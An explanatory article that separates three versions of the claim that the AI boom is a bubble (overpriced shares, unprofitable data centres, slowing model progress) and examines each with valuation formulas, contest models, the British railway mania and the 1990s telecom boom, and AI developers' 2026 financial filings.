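# Can claims of an AI bubble be tested? Data-centre spending, inference costs and gains between model generations

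## What it means to call the AI boom a bubble

The AI boom is the surge of investment in artificial intelligence that followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the money goes into data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that produce and run AI models. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle do much of the building. The industry calls these five American companies hyperscalers because they run cloud data centres on a very large scale. In *bubbel trubbel*, a recorded conversation with the economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Krugman (2026) observed that the companies' cash flow no longer pays for what they are building.

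Many people call this a bubble. They can mean at least three things by it:

- The price claim: AI shares cost more than their expected future earnings justify.
- The investment claim: AI data centres will earn less than the capital put into them costs. Economists call this overinvestment.
- The plateau claim: AI models are improving more slowly, so the revenue that investors expect will not arrive.

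Evidence for one of these can be no evidence at all for another.

### From a data centre to a share price

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A company pays for these assets up front but spreads the cost in its accounts over their useful life, the number of years it expects to use them. It can therefore report a profit in a year when it spends more cash than it brings in. Suppose its operations bring in $100 million of cash in a year and it spends $120 million on chips with a useful life of six years. It records only $20 million of that spending as an expense that year, which leaves a profit of $80 million. Its free cash flow, the cash from operations less capex, is minus $20 million.

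Both figures are correct. Negative free cash flow means that the company is borrowing or drawing down its savings, but it is weak evidence about whether the chips were a good purchase. Milano and Gould warn in *The Pitfalls of Free Cash Flow* that managers who judge a single period by free cash flow will tend to invest too little.

The chips are used for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers. A developer has to pay for training before it knows the model's commercial value, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. Inference brings in the revenue, but every answer also costs money to produce. Developers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text that models read and write.

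A data centre supplies computing, computing produces tokens, customers pay for tokens, and whatever remains after costs is free cash flow. Investors pay for shares according to how much of that cash they expect. This process can fail at any step, since chips can sit idle, users can decline to pay, or revenue can fail to cover the electricity. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, trace a similar sequence and see the danger in investors paying for free cash flow while most of the evidence still concerns spending and capacity.

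### Fundamental value and the part left over

The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth given the cash its owner can expect from it. Later cash counts for less, because the owner has to wait for it and it may never come. The standard formula therefore divides each payment by one plus the discount rate, raised to the power of its year:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $C_t$ is the cash that investors expect in year $t$, and $r$ is the discount rate, the yearly return they demand for tying up money at that level of risk. If $r$ is 10%, an asset expected to pay $110 in one year and $121 in two is worth 110/1.1 + 121/1.21, or $200. If it sells for $260, the extra $60 is the bubble. The price $P$ is the fundamental value $F$ plus the bubble $B$, or $P = F + B$.

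Why would anyone pay the extra $60? Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, gives the usual answer, which is that owners believe they can resell at a still higher price. That belief has a consequence one can calculate. The $60 brings in no payments of its own, so a buyer who wants 10% a year must expect it to grow to $66 by next year. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, derives this rule for the simple case without uncertainty:

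$$B_{t+1} = (1+r)\,B_t$$

With a one-in-four chance that the bubble bursts during the year, the buyer needs it to reach $88 if it survives, since three quarters of $88 is $66. A bubble of this kind can exist only if it grows quickly, and statistical bubble tests look for signs of that growth in share prices.

People also use the word "bubble" in other ways. The historian Charles Kindleberger meant a rapid rise in price that eventually collapses, but many rapid rises don't collapse. *Why Bubbles Occur* cites a search through US industries between 1928 and 2012 that found 40 booms in share prices. Prices fell by at least 40% within two years in 21 of them and kept rising in the other 19. The economist Robert Shiller defines a bubble by its psychology, in which news of rising prices spreads enthusiasm from person to person and the stories that justify the prices grow along with it. By that definition,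 the AI boom looks less like a bubble than its predecessors did. Krugman remembers bars showing financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s, and sees no comparable popular obsession now. But economic theorists typically define a bubble as overvaluation, and the price claim applies that definition to AI shares.

Its one large drawback is that nobody can observe fundamental value. *Why Bubbles Occur* gives the example of a house, whose value depends on the rent it will fetch in 20, 50 or 100 years. The discount rate is also a matter of judgement. An asset that pays $10 a year for ever is worth $200 at a discount rate of 5% and $125 at 8%, so two investors who agree about every future payment can still value it $75 apart.

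Bubbles are also hard to identify because fundamental value is an average over possible futures. A share with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,100 next year, and otherwise nothing, is worth $100 today at a 10% discount rate. The buyer loses everything nine times out of ten, even though the price was right. Furman made the same point about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, arguing that even a fairly small probability that it comes to dominate the world economy could justify its valuation. A later disappointment is therefore weak evidence that the earlier price was wrong. The economist Eugene Fama goes further and doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it ends.

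### How the three claims come apart

Each claim can be true while the others are false, as some examples with invented numbers show. Every data centre in these examples costs $100 million and pays out once, a year later, and its investors want a 10% return.

Suppose a data centre will pay $121 million, which makes it worth $110 million today, and building it was sensible. If shares in a company that owns only this data centre sell for $200 million in total, the buyers are overpaying by $90 million. The price claim is then true even though the investment claim is false. Something close to this happened to Amazon. Knowledge at Wharton's *Decoding the AI Bubble* reports that its share price fell 94% between late 1999 and late 2001, and the company later became a hyperscaler.

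Next, suppose a company with an advertising business worth $400 million builds a data centre that will pay only $77 million and so is worth $70 million today. The company has wasted $30 million. But investors have noticed, so the shares sell for $470 million in total, which is what the company is worth. The investment claim is true of this company, but the price claim is not.

The investment claim sets a higher bar than making a profit. A data centre that cost $100 million and returned $105 million would gain $5 million but still fall short if the same money could have been expected to earn $10 million at the same risk. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) applies the same standard when it compares an investment with other uses of the capital.

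For the plateau claim, suppose investors expected a data centre to pay $150 million, but models improved more slowly than they had hoped and it paid $115.5 million. At the start of the year, once the slowdown was clear, the data centre was worth $105 million, and its shares sold for that. Although the plateau was real and revenue fell short of expectations, the data centre still earned more than it cost, and those who bought after the bad news paid a fair price.

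A model can also improve quickly while its maker makes no profit. For example, a developer might spend $100 million training a model far better than last year's. If rivals match it within months, competition could push the price of tokens down to the cost of inference. The developer would then sell $40 million of answers that cost $40 million to produce, and recover none of the $100 million. Furman described two forces that make this more likely. Customers can easily switch developers, and as models improve, an older one is more often good enough. Furman compared this to a car that reaches 1,000 miles an hour, which would interest mainly racing drivers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats this as something to measure: the rate at which a model version's rental value declines with age.

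In that last example, the developer's investors lost money while the owner of the data centre collected its rent. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) draws a related distinction between a bust in which the technology disappoints and one in which it works but the companies selling it cannot capture the gains. In the second kind, businesses that only use AI could do well.

Writers often combine claims about AI progress with claims about investment returns. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, Storm (2025) argues that the strategy of adding ever more data, chips and money to models must fail and that the data-centre investment bubble will pop. If models keep improving but the data centres still lose money, only the second prediction will have come true, and the reasons may be unrelated to the first.

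The claims are nevertheless related in practice. *Why Bubbles Occur* notes that a price above fundamental value can encourage people to create assets that cost more than they are worth. EconoFact adds that share-price bubbles and overbuilding typically occur together, as they did with the American railways in the nineteenth century and the internet in the 1990s. But they don't always occur together, so a test of one claim cannot replace a test of another.

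### Why "AI" is too broad to test

Even a single claim needs a narrower subject than "AI". A chipmaker with high margins and a start-up with a thin product built on someone else's model face quite different risks. Wang and Chen therefore split the industry into layers and diagnose each one separately. The main ones are these:

| Layer | What supports its value | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
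| Chips | Real sales, high margins, scarce supply | Investors mistake a temporary shortage for lasting demand; a few customers account for most orders |
| Cloud platforms | Established business customers, strong finances | Companies build to keep up with rivals and earn little on the extra capacity |
| Data centres and power | Long-term need for computing, limited electricity | Owners take on long debts for equipment that ages quickly |
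| Model makers | Fast adoption | High training and inference costs; rival models become interchangeable |
| Applications | Useful automation of particular kinds of work | Customers can leave easily; too many similar products |

Wang and Chen also propose four grades for a layer. A "buildout" is heavy investment backed by plausible cash flow, and a "boom" is fast, uncertain growth with improving fundamentals. "Bubble risk" means that prices are rising faster than fundamentals, and a "fragile bubble" also involves worsening economics and dependence on outside financing. As of May 2026, they judged AI to be a real technological revolution with bubble-like pricing in some places, chiefly private model makers, thinly profitable application companies and speculative data-centre projects. They thought the large listed infrastructure companies had much firmer support.

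This seems a sensible way to organise the question, but it is a judgement, because Wang and Chen ran none of the statistical procedures they recommend. They also put no numbers on the boundaries between the four grades, so one person could class a company as "boom" and another, using the same data, could class it as "bubble risk".

The layers are also hard to separate in company accounts. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in February 2026 that large US technology firms operate across all layers of the supply chain, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. Wang and Chen write that public companies often don't report AI revenue separately. An investor who buys an Alphabet share, for example, pays a single price for a stake in its chip design, cloud, AI model and advertising businesses.

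### What makes a claim testable

A testable claim names a quantity that someone measures, a threshold and a date, and some possible result would show it to be false. Most talk of bubbles fails to meet at least one of these requirements. In a forecasting class transcribed by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that pundits make dramatic statements without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can score them afterwards.

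Furman's own record shows why a bubble claim needs a threshold and a date. In April 2017 Furman decided that Tesla was a bubble because its market value had passed those of Ford and General Motors while it made a tiny fraction of their cars. The shares have since risen by about 2,000%, so a 95% fall would only return them to roughly their price at the time. Furman concedes that no future collapse would make the call correct, but because the call had no threshold or date, a more stubborn forecaster could keep waiting to be proved right.

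A list of indicators can test whether there is a bubble only if it gives the level at which each would count for or against one. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) lists six relevant indicators (investment levels, construction times, adoption, prices, competition and public trust) but doesn't give such a level for any of them.

The wording of a claim also affects whether it can be tested. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand to London", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. These may come months apart.

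Betting and forecasting sites have had to define when a bubble has burst, since they need to settle their questions. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* reproduces the rules of one market on the betting site Polymarket, which require at least three events from a list to occur within a set period. The list includes a closing price for the chipmaker Nvidia 50% below its all-time high, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, and the acquisition of OpenAI. Mantic's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* copies a simpler question from the forecasting site Manifold. The bubble counts as popped if a fund holding seven large technology companies falls by 35% or more within ten trading days. The answer was "no" for both the end of 2025 and the end of March 2026.

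These questions can be tested, but they don't test the price claim. A fund that lost 2% every week for a year would end up about 65% down without ever meeting the Manifold rule. A war could trigger the rule even if shares had been fairly priced. A rival's purchase of OpenAI would count as a sign of a downturn even if the rival paid a very high price.

A better test measures what the claim is about. To test the investment claim, one could predict that the data centres a named company opened in 2026 will have returned less cash by the end of 2031 than their cost plus 9% a year. To test the plateau claim, one could predict that the best score on a fixed set of tasks will rise less in 2027 than it did in 2026, although this covers only the slowdown, and the missing revenue needs a separate test. The price claim is the hardest to test. One could predict that AI shares bought today will return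 less than government bonds over ten years, but low returns might result from bad luck rather than from shares being overpriced today. Tests of this claim therefore have to rely on indirect signs or on many cases at once.

### The boom so far

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and the use of AI spreads quickly among individuals and firms.
- October 2025: Bernstein and Ryan Cummings argue in the *New York Times* that the gap between AI spending and plausible earnings suggests a bubble.
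- November 2025: Talk of a bubble has moved from the fringes of public debate to the mainstream, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In Search of the AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals* (2025).
- Early 2026: AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, bring developers a surge of revenue. The journalist Derek Thompson, who had expected revenue to lag behind spending, has second thoughts about the bubble.
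- During 2026: Companies borrow much more to pay for data centres, which Bernstein names as a worry that was not yet there in October 2025.
- September 2026: Some economists think the bubble is "leaking air", in the words of a CBS News headline.
- Autumn 2026: AI shares fall sharply.
- November 2026: Bernstein calls the boom "probably a bubble", Krugman is "surprisingly uncertain", and Furman takes different sides on different days.
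- December 2026: Share prices remain below their autumn peak, and economists still disagree about whether the boom is a bubble.

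## The case that the spending will not be earned back

People who expect AI data centres to lose money need not doubt the technology. They argue that a technology can transform an economy while the companies that build it earn very little. Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel memorial prize in economics, wrote in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026) that AI is certainly not a passing fad. His *Technology Bubbles* (2025) describes an earlier boom of this kind, when enthusiasts were right about what the technology would do. In *I’ve done some sums and concluded many AI investors could lose their shirts* (2026), the Irish economist John FitzGerald wrote that he found it hard to see how AI could deliver a return for investors.

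### Krugman's prediction of October 2026

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School had projected, from the industry's announced plans, the largest investment boom in American history relative to the size of the economy. On 29 October 2026, Krugman predicted in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* that this will not happen, because companies will have to postpone or cancel many of the projects.

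Lenders are withdrawing just as data-centre construction has come to depend on borrowing, because they have begun to doubt that the developers of the most advanced models will earn enough. The most obvious threat to their earnings is competition from Chinese models that are less powerful but much cheaper, and good enough for many businesses. As evidence of lenders' doubts, Krugman points to the price of insurance against a borrower's default, which had risen sharply since the summer for several AI companies, most of all for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

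The other reason is public hostility. Most Americans oppose new data centres, both near their homes and elsewhere in the country, and builders need permits from local governments. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. New Mexico officials have repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline that would power a huge Oracle project.

Krugman's prediction would clearly be wrong if companies completed everything they have announced on schedule. But large construction projects often run late, so some delay was likely anyway. Krugman gives no date or amount, and says only that the two obstacles will "greatly slow" investment. Suppose companies had planned to raise their spending by 40% in 2027 and raised it by 20%. Krugman could call that a great slowdown, even though a critic could point out that spending had reached another record. Anyone could check a prediction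 that the five hyperscalers' combined capex will be lower in 2027 than in 2026.

Krugman has made a more precise prediction before, and it failed. In 1998 he wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recalls this in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

Even a sharp slowdown in construction would be weak evidence for the investment claim, which is about what data centres earn. A town can refuse a permit for a data centre that would have been very profitable, and if enough towns do this, the owners of existing data centres may be able to charge more. Krugman welcomes a slowdown because it would save investors from wasting money, but nobody will be able to measure losses that never happened. The withdrawal of lenders is more direct evidence because they have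 their own money at stake, though they can misjudge an investment too.

### How sensible firms overinvest together

Rich and experienced companies may keep increasing their spending, even if it is unlikely to pay off, because they are in a race. Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, described the boom as a race in a 2026 speech, TechNode Global reported. Chia said the race might wind down if someone wins it or if financing becomes more expensive.

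Economists study such races with a model called a Tullock contest. Several firms compete for a prize, and each firm's expected share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If firm $i$ spends $x_i$, all firms together spend $X$, and the prize is worth $V$, then the firm's expected profit is

$$\pi_i = V\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i$$

Suppose five equal firms compete for future AI profits worth $1 trillion today. If each spends $10 billion, each can expect a fifth of the prize, or $200 billion, and a profit of $190 billion. This can't last, because a firm that raised its spending to $160 billion while the others stayed at $10 billion would account for 80% of total spending. It could then expect $800 billion of the prize and a profit of $640 billion. The other four firms have the same incentive to spend more.

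Spending settles at the level where no firm can gain by changing its own. At that level one more dollar of spending brings exactly one more dollar of expected prize. For $n$ equal firms this gives

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

With five firms, each spends 4/25 of the prize, or $160 billion. Together they spend $800 billion, or 80% of the prize, and each expects a profit of only $40 billion. If one firm alone cut its spending to $100 billion, its expected profit would fall to about $35 billion. So each firm is acting sensibly given what the others do, even though they could have divided the prize the same way by spending $50 billion in total.

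These firms still make money as a group, so the model does not establish the investment claim. It does show how little room the race leaves for error. If the prize turns out to be worth $700 billion, the group loses $100 billion. If one firm takes the whole $1 trillion, it gains $840 billion and the other four lose $160 billion each, even though the investment is profitable overall.

The firms' expected profit depends on the version of the model. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula with a parameter for how strongly extra spending improves a firm's chances. The example above sets this parameter to 1, and with five firms the expected profit disappears once it reaches 1.25. By contrast, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that when firms compete over many rounds, their expected spending always stays below the value of the prize. *Success functions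 in large contests* (2024) finds that total spending can exceed the prizes if the prizes are large enough and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, though a firm that foresaw this would do better to stay out.

In the basic contest, spending only moves shares of a fixed prize from one firm to another, whereas a real data centre also produces something that customers want. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, brings the model closer to the AI industry. In this version, firms compete for a few dominant positions and finance themselves partly with debt and by taking stakes in one another. Using company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's numbers, the paper estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The estimate rises to around three times where demand is less elastic, meaning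 that lower prices attract few extra purchases. In that case, additional capacity presumably takes more revenue from rivals than it creates.

In the model, a larger boom also ends in a deeper bust, because AI hardware has few other uses and indebted firms that have to sell it quickly get low prices. Firms that rush to commit money early, in the hope of a head start, make a bust more likely. Only a strong gain in productivity from AI can sustain the boom.

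These results support the view that the race encourages overbuilding, but the estimate of 1.5 does not measure losses. "Efficient" here means best for society, and a firm can invest more than that and still earn its cost of capital. The model also assumes that a few winners will take most of the market. The data help determine how much overinvestment follows from this assumption, but they can't show that the assumption is right.

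### Britain's railway mania of the 1840s

People who hold this position also appeal to history. The Bank for International Settlements wrote in its 2026 annual report that the investment booms in canals, railways and the internet all ended in reversals that brought on recessions, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). The British railway boom of the 1840s is a particularly good case because detailed figures survive and the technology plainly succeeded.

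In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Parliament had to approve each new line, and between 1844 and 1847 it approved more than 9,000 miles. Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. The figures that Odlyzko collects show what happened next:

| Year | Investment during the year (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
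|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 11.4 | 1,890 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |

Revenue grew in each of these years, but the network grew faster, so revenue per mile fell. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, four times the actual figure. He thinks they could have seen the problem in advance, because £60 million was more than a tenth of the British economy and about as much as the national government collected in taxes.

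An index of railway shares fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had cost £50, risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. But construction continued for years after share prices peaked, and spending was highest in 1847. A half-finished line earned nothing, so investors preferred to complete it for a small return. If AI companies reason the same way, their capital spending could stay high for some time after their shares fall.

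The railways fell short even of their own official forecasts, which were much more modest than investors' hopes and implied a yearly profit of about 7% of capital. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. For example, a line expected to cost £100 to build and earn £7 a year in profit needed yearly revenue of £11.67. It would instead have cost £150 and taken in about £7.60 a year, half of it profit. That is a return of roughly 2.5%, at a time when government bonds paid about 3%.

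Not everyone agrees that this was a bubble. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, compared the prices of established railways with those of twenty large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. When Campbell accounted only for current dividends and risk, railway shares looked too expensive in between 31 and 110 of those weeks, depending on the method. After he also allowed for later dividend growth, they did not look too expensive in any week. Investors at the time could only guess at that growth, so the result doesn't show that they reasoned well. It also addresses only the price claim, and only for railways that were already running when the boom began. Whether the new lines earned back their cost is a separate question, and Campbell's data suggest that they did poorly. The established companies, many of which had bought or built new lines, saw their dividends fall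 from 7.2% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.9% at the end of 1850.

The railways eventually did very well. By 1905 they brought in £109 million a year, and in the early 1920s the network reached about 24,000 miles, close to what the enthusiasts of 1845 had imagined. Most ordinary shareholders of the 1840s did not benefit in time. *The Economist* judged in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but "commercially, they are great failures".

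### The American telecom boom of 1996 to 2002

In 1996 a new law opened America's local telephone markets to competition, and companies rushed to build networks for the internet. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing that boom with the one in AI, reports that yearly investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. According to Odlyzko, the new long-distance fibre-optic networks alone cost on the order of $100 billion.

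The companies relied on a forecast that was badly wrong. People in the industry repeated that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, a figure that came from one carrier's marketing. Odlyzko measured the traffic and found that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second.

By the early 2000s companies had laid more than 80 million miles of fibre in the United States, and most of it probably sat unused for years. Long-distance capacity became about 90% cheaper by some measures. Many carriers had borrowed heavily and could not repay. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion. Among the equipment makers, Cisco's shares fell by 89% and regained their 2000 peak only in December 2025, while Nortel, once worth about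 $398 billion, went bankrupt in 2009.

The fibre is in heavy use today, and later owners profited from the surplus. But the episode is an imperfect precedent for AI because several carriers, including WorldCom, had committed accounting fraud, so overbuilding was only part of what ruined their investors.

### Whether these cases are a fair guide to AI

An obvious objection is that two disasters are a selective sample. Books about manias tend to concentrate on the ones that ended badly. Kindleberger's history of financial crises, for instance, explicitly left out expansions that did not end in a crisis. Prices kept rising after 19 of the 40 booms in American industry share prices mentioned earlier.

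Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) supplies a counterexample from the same industry and country. In the mid-1830s British investors, encouraged by a couple of early successes, invested heavily in railways. Share prices soared and then collapsed, and construction cost about twice what was planned. In January 1840 the stock market valued one large group of lines, on which shareholders had spent £18.0 million, at only £14.9 million. But dividends rose, and by the mid-1840s investors were earning more than the market return. Someone who bought one share in the London and South Western Railway at the start and met every later request for money would have paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843, when the holding was worth £172.

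A test of the investment claim in 1840 would probably have confirmed it, but the same test in 1845 would have rejected it. Such a test must therefore wait until the assets have had time to earn. Unfortunately, the success also encouraged investors to trust the much larger boom that followed.

AI hardware doesn't last as long as railways or fibre, which is the most worrying difference between them. *The Capex Cycle* notes that fibre stays useful for decades, whereas chipmakers replace their leading chips about every two years and the rental price of older ones drops quickly. A railway built ten years too early could still be used when passengers came, but a chip bought ten years too early will probably be worth very little by the time there is demand for it. However, a surplus of chips should clear sooner than a surplus of fibre, because owners can stop replacing old chips.

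The companies building data centres are also richer than the telecom carriers, which borrowed against earnings that were weak or, in the worst cases, invented. The five hyperscalers spent about $448 billion on capex in 2025, and as of June 2026 *The Capex Cycle* still judged that the large companies were paying for most of their building with cash from established businesses. Funding from cash makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely, although shareholders would still bear the loss if the data centres failed to pay. The June judgement holds less well now, given the growing dependence on borrowing that Krugman described four months later.

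Perhaps the most important difference is demand. Traffic grew more slowly than telecom companies had forecast, while AI developers already report fast-growing revenue, though it is still far below the industry's spending.

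## The case that demand justifies the spending

AI developers and cloud companies defend the spending by saying that they can sell all the computing capacity they have, that revenue is growing faster than it did at any earlier large company, and that building too little would cost them more than building too much. These claims became much easier to check in autumn 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts so that it could sell shares.

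### Why companies would rather build too much

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2025 that the company expected to be short of cloud capacity until at least mid-2026. Demand kept growing, and in the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and by 103% at Google's, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

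Anthropic's filing shows that it spent $5.0 billion in the same quarter on computing rented at short notice. The company said this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer that is short of capacity must pay such prices or turn customers away.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity. Whether this is right depends on profit margins. Suppose one unit of capacity costs $c$ and brings in $p$ if a customer uses it, and nothing otherwise. Another unit is worth adding as long as $p$ times the chance that someone will use it exceeds $c$. The company should therefore stop at the capacity $K$ where the chance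 that demand $D$ exceeds it is

$$\Pr(D > K) = \frac{c}{p}$$

If a unit costs $1 million and can bring in $3 million, the company should build until the chance of running short falls to one in three, even though it will probably end up with idle capacity. If a price war cuts the $3 million to $1.25 million, the company should build less and accept an 80% chance of running short, even with the same demand forecast. Pichai's argument therefore holds only while margins are wide.

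### How fast Anthropic has grown

The filing gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion for the third quarter alone. The table shows the first three quarters of 2026 in billions of dollars. Its figures come from the filing, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, except for a few calculated from them by subtraction or division.

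| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure expense | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

A year earlier, third-quarter revenue had been $1.4 billion. Google took more than nine years, from 2005 to 2014, to grow from quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to its earnings releases. Anthropic (2025) already described itself as the fastest-growing technology company when its revenue was a small fraction of today's.

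Still, at least one other large company has grown this fast. The vaccine maker BioNTech increased its revenue from about €0.5 billion in 2020 to €19 billion in 2021, according to its annual reports. By 2023 its revenue had fallen to €3.8 billion. Fast growth shows that customers want a product now, but it is weak evidence that the demand will last.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price reductions alone took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, blamed a period when customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in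 the fourth quarter.

October's figures support that expectation, though they use a different measure. Anthropic reported a "run rate" of $81 billion a year at the end of October, about $10 billion more than a month earlier. The company calculates it by multiplying the latest 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times the latest monthly subscription fees. Third-quarter revenue times four is only $68 billion. Any growing company's run rate will exceed its past revenue, but the measure assumes that the latest four weeks are typical, so one busy month can push it up. As Ehsan notes, the filing says that the figure is not a forecast and that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

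### A $104 billion loss that used almost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

The adjustment mostly concerns convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and the lender may instead of repayment take shares that were worth $1 billion when the loan was made. If the share price rises fivefold, the lender's claim is worth $5 billion. The accounts show the extra $4 billion as a loss although the company has paid out no money, so a higher share price produces a larger reported loss.

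The charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the lenders take their shares. But it doesn't show whether selling access to Claude is profitable. The same rise in value can appear as a profit in an investor's accounts. Amazon, which had lent Anthropic $8.0 billion through such notes, reported a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic.

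The operating loss, which leaves out financing, was $1.3 billion over the nine months. It included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Before capital expenditure, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. Defenders of the boom can fairly say that Anthropic built its business with very little of its investors' money.

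### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's future obligations are the weaker part of its case. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. According to Sacra, payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the year after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

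The first year's bill roughly equals Anthropic's current yearly revenue. After that, the payments due before 2031 average $116 billion a year. In the third quarter, the company had $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of computing expense. To keep that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times the present level. Reaching that level would require far slower growth than Anthropic has managed so far, but the growth would have to continue for years.

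Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article citing Reuters, reports that an earlier draft of the filing listed at least $518 billion of commitments, 80% of them non-cancellable. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice.

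Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Most pay by usage, and many can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, contracts guaranteed the company only $13.8 billion of future revenue, or about $1 for every $65 it has committed to spend. This mismatch isn't necessarily unreasonable, since supermarkets also sign long leases without contracts from their shoppers. But supermarkets can rely on steady food sales, while AI customers have had only a few years to form habits. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to several years of minimum spending.

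### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic also has a large reserve. Before its share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The public offering was worth $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares from Anthropic. The sales brought the total to about $264 billion before fees, enough to cover almost 60% of the payments due before 2031.

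Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, calls the offering the largest initial public offering on record. This demand for the shares doesn't refute the price claim, because buyers in a bubble would want them too. The sale matters more for the investment claim because it makes Anthropic less likely to default on its obligations to the companies building data centres for it.

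### OpenAI earns less and loses more

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

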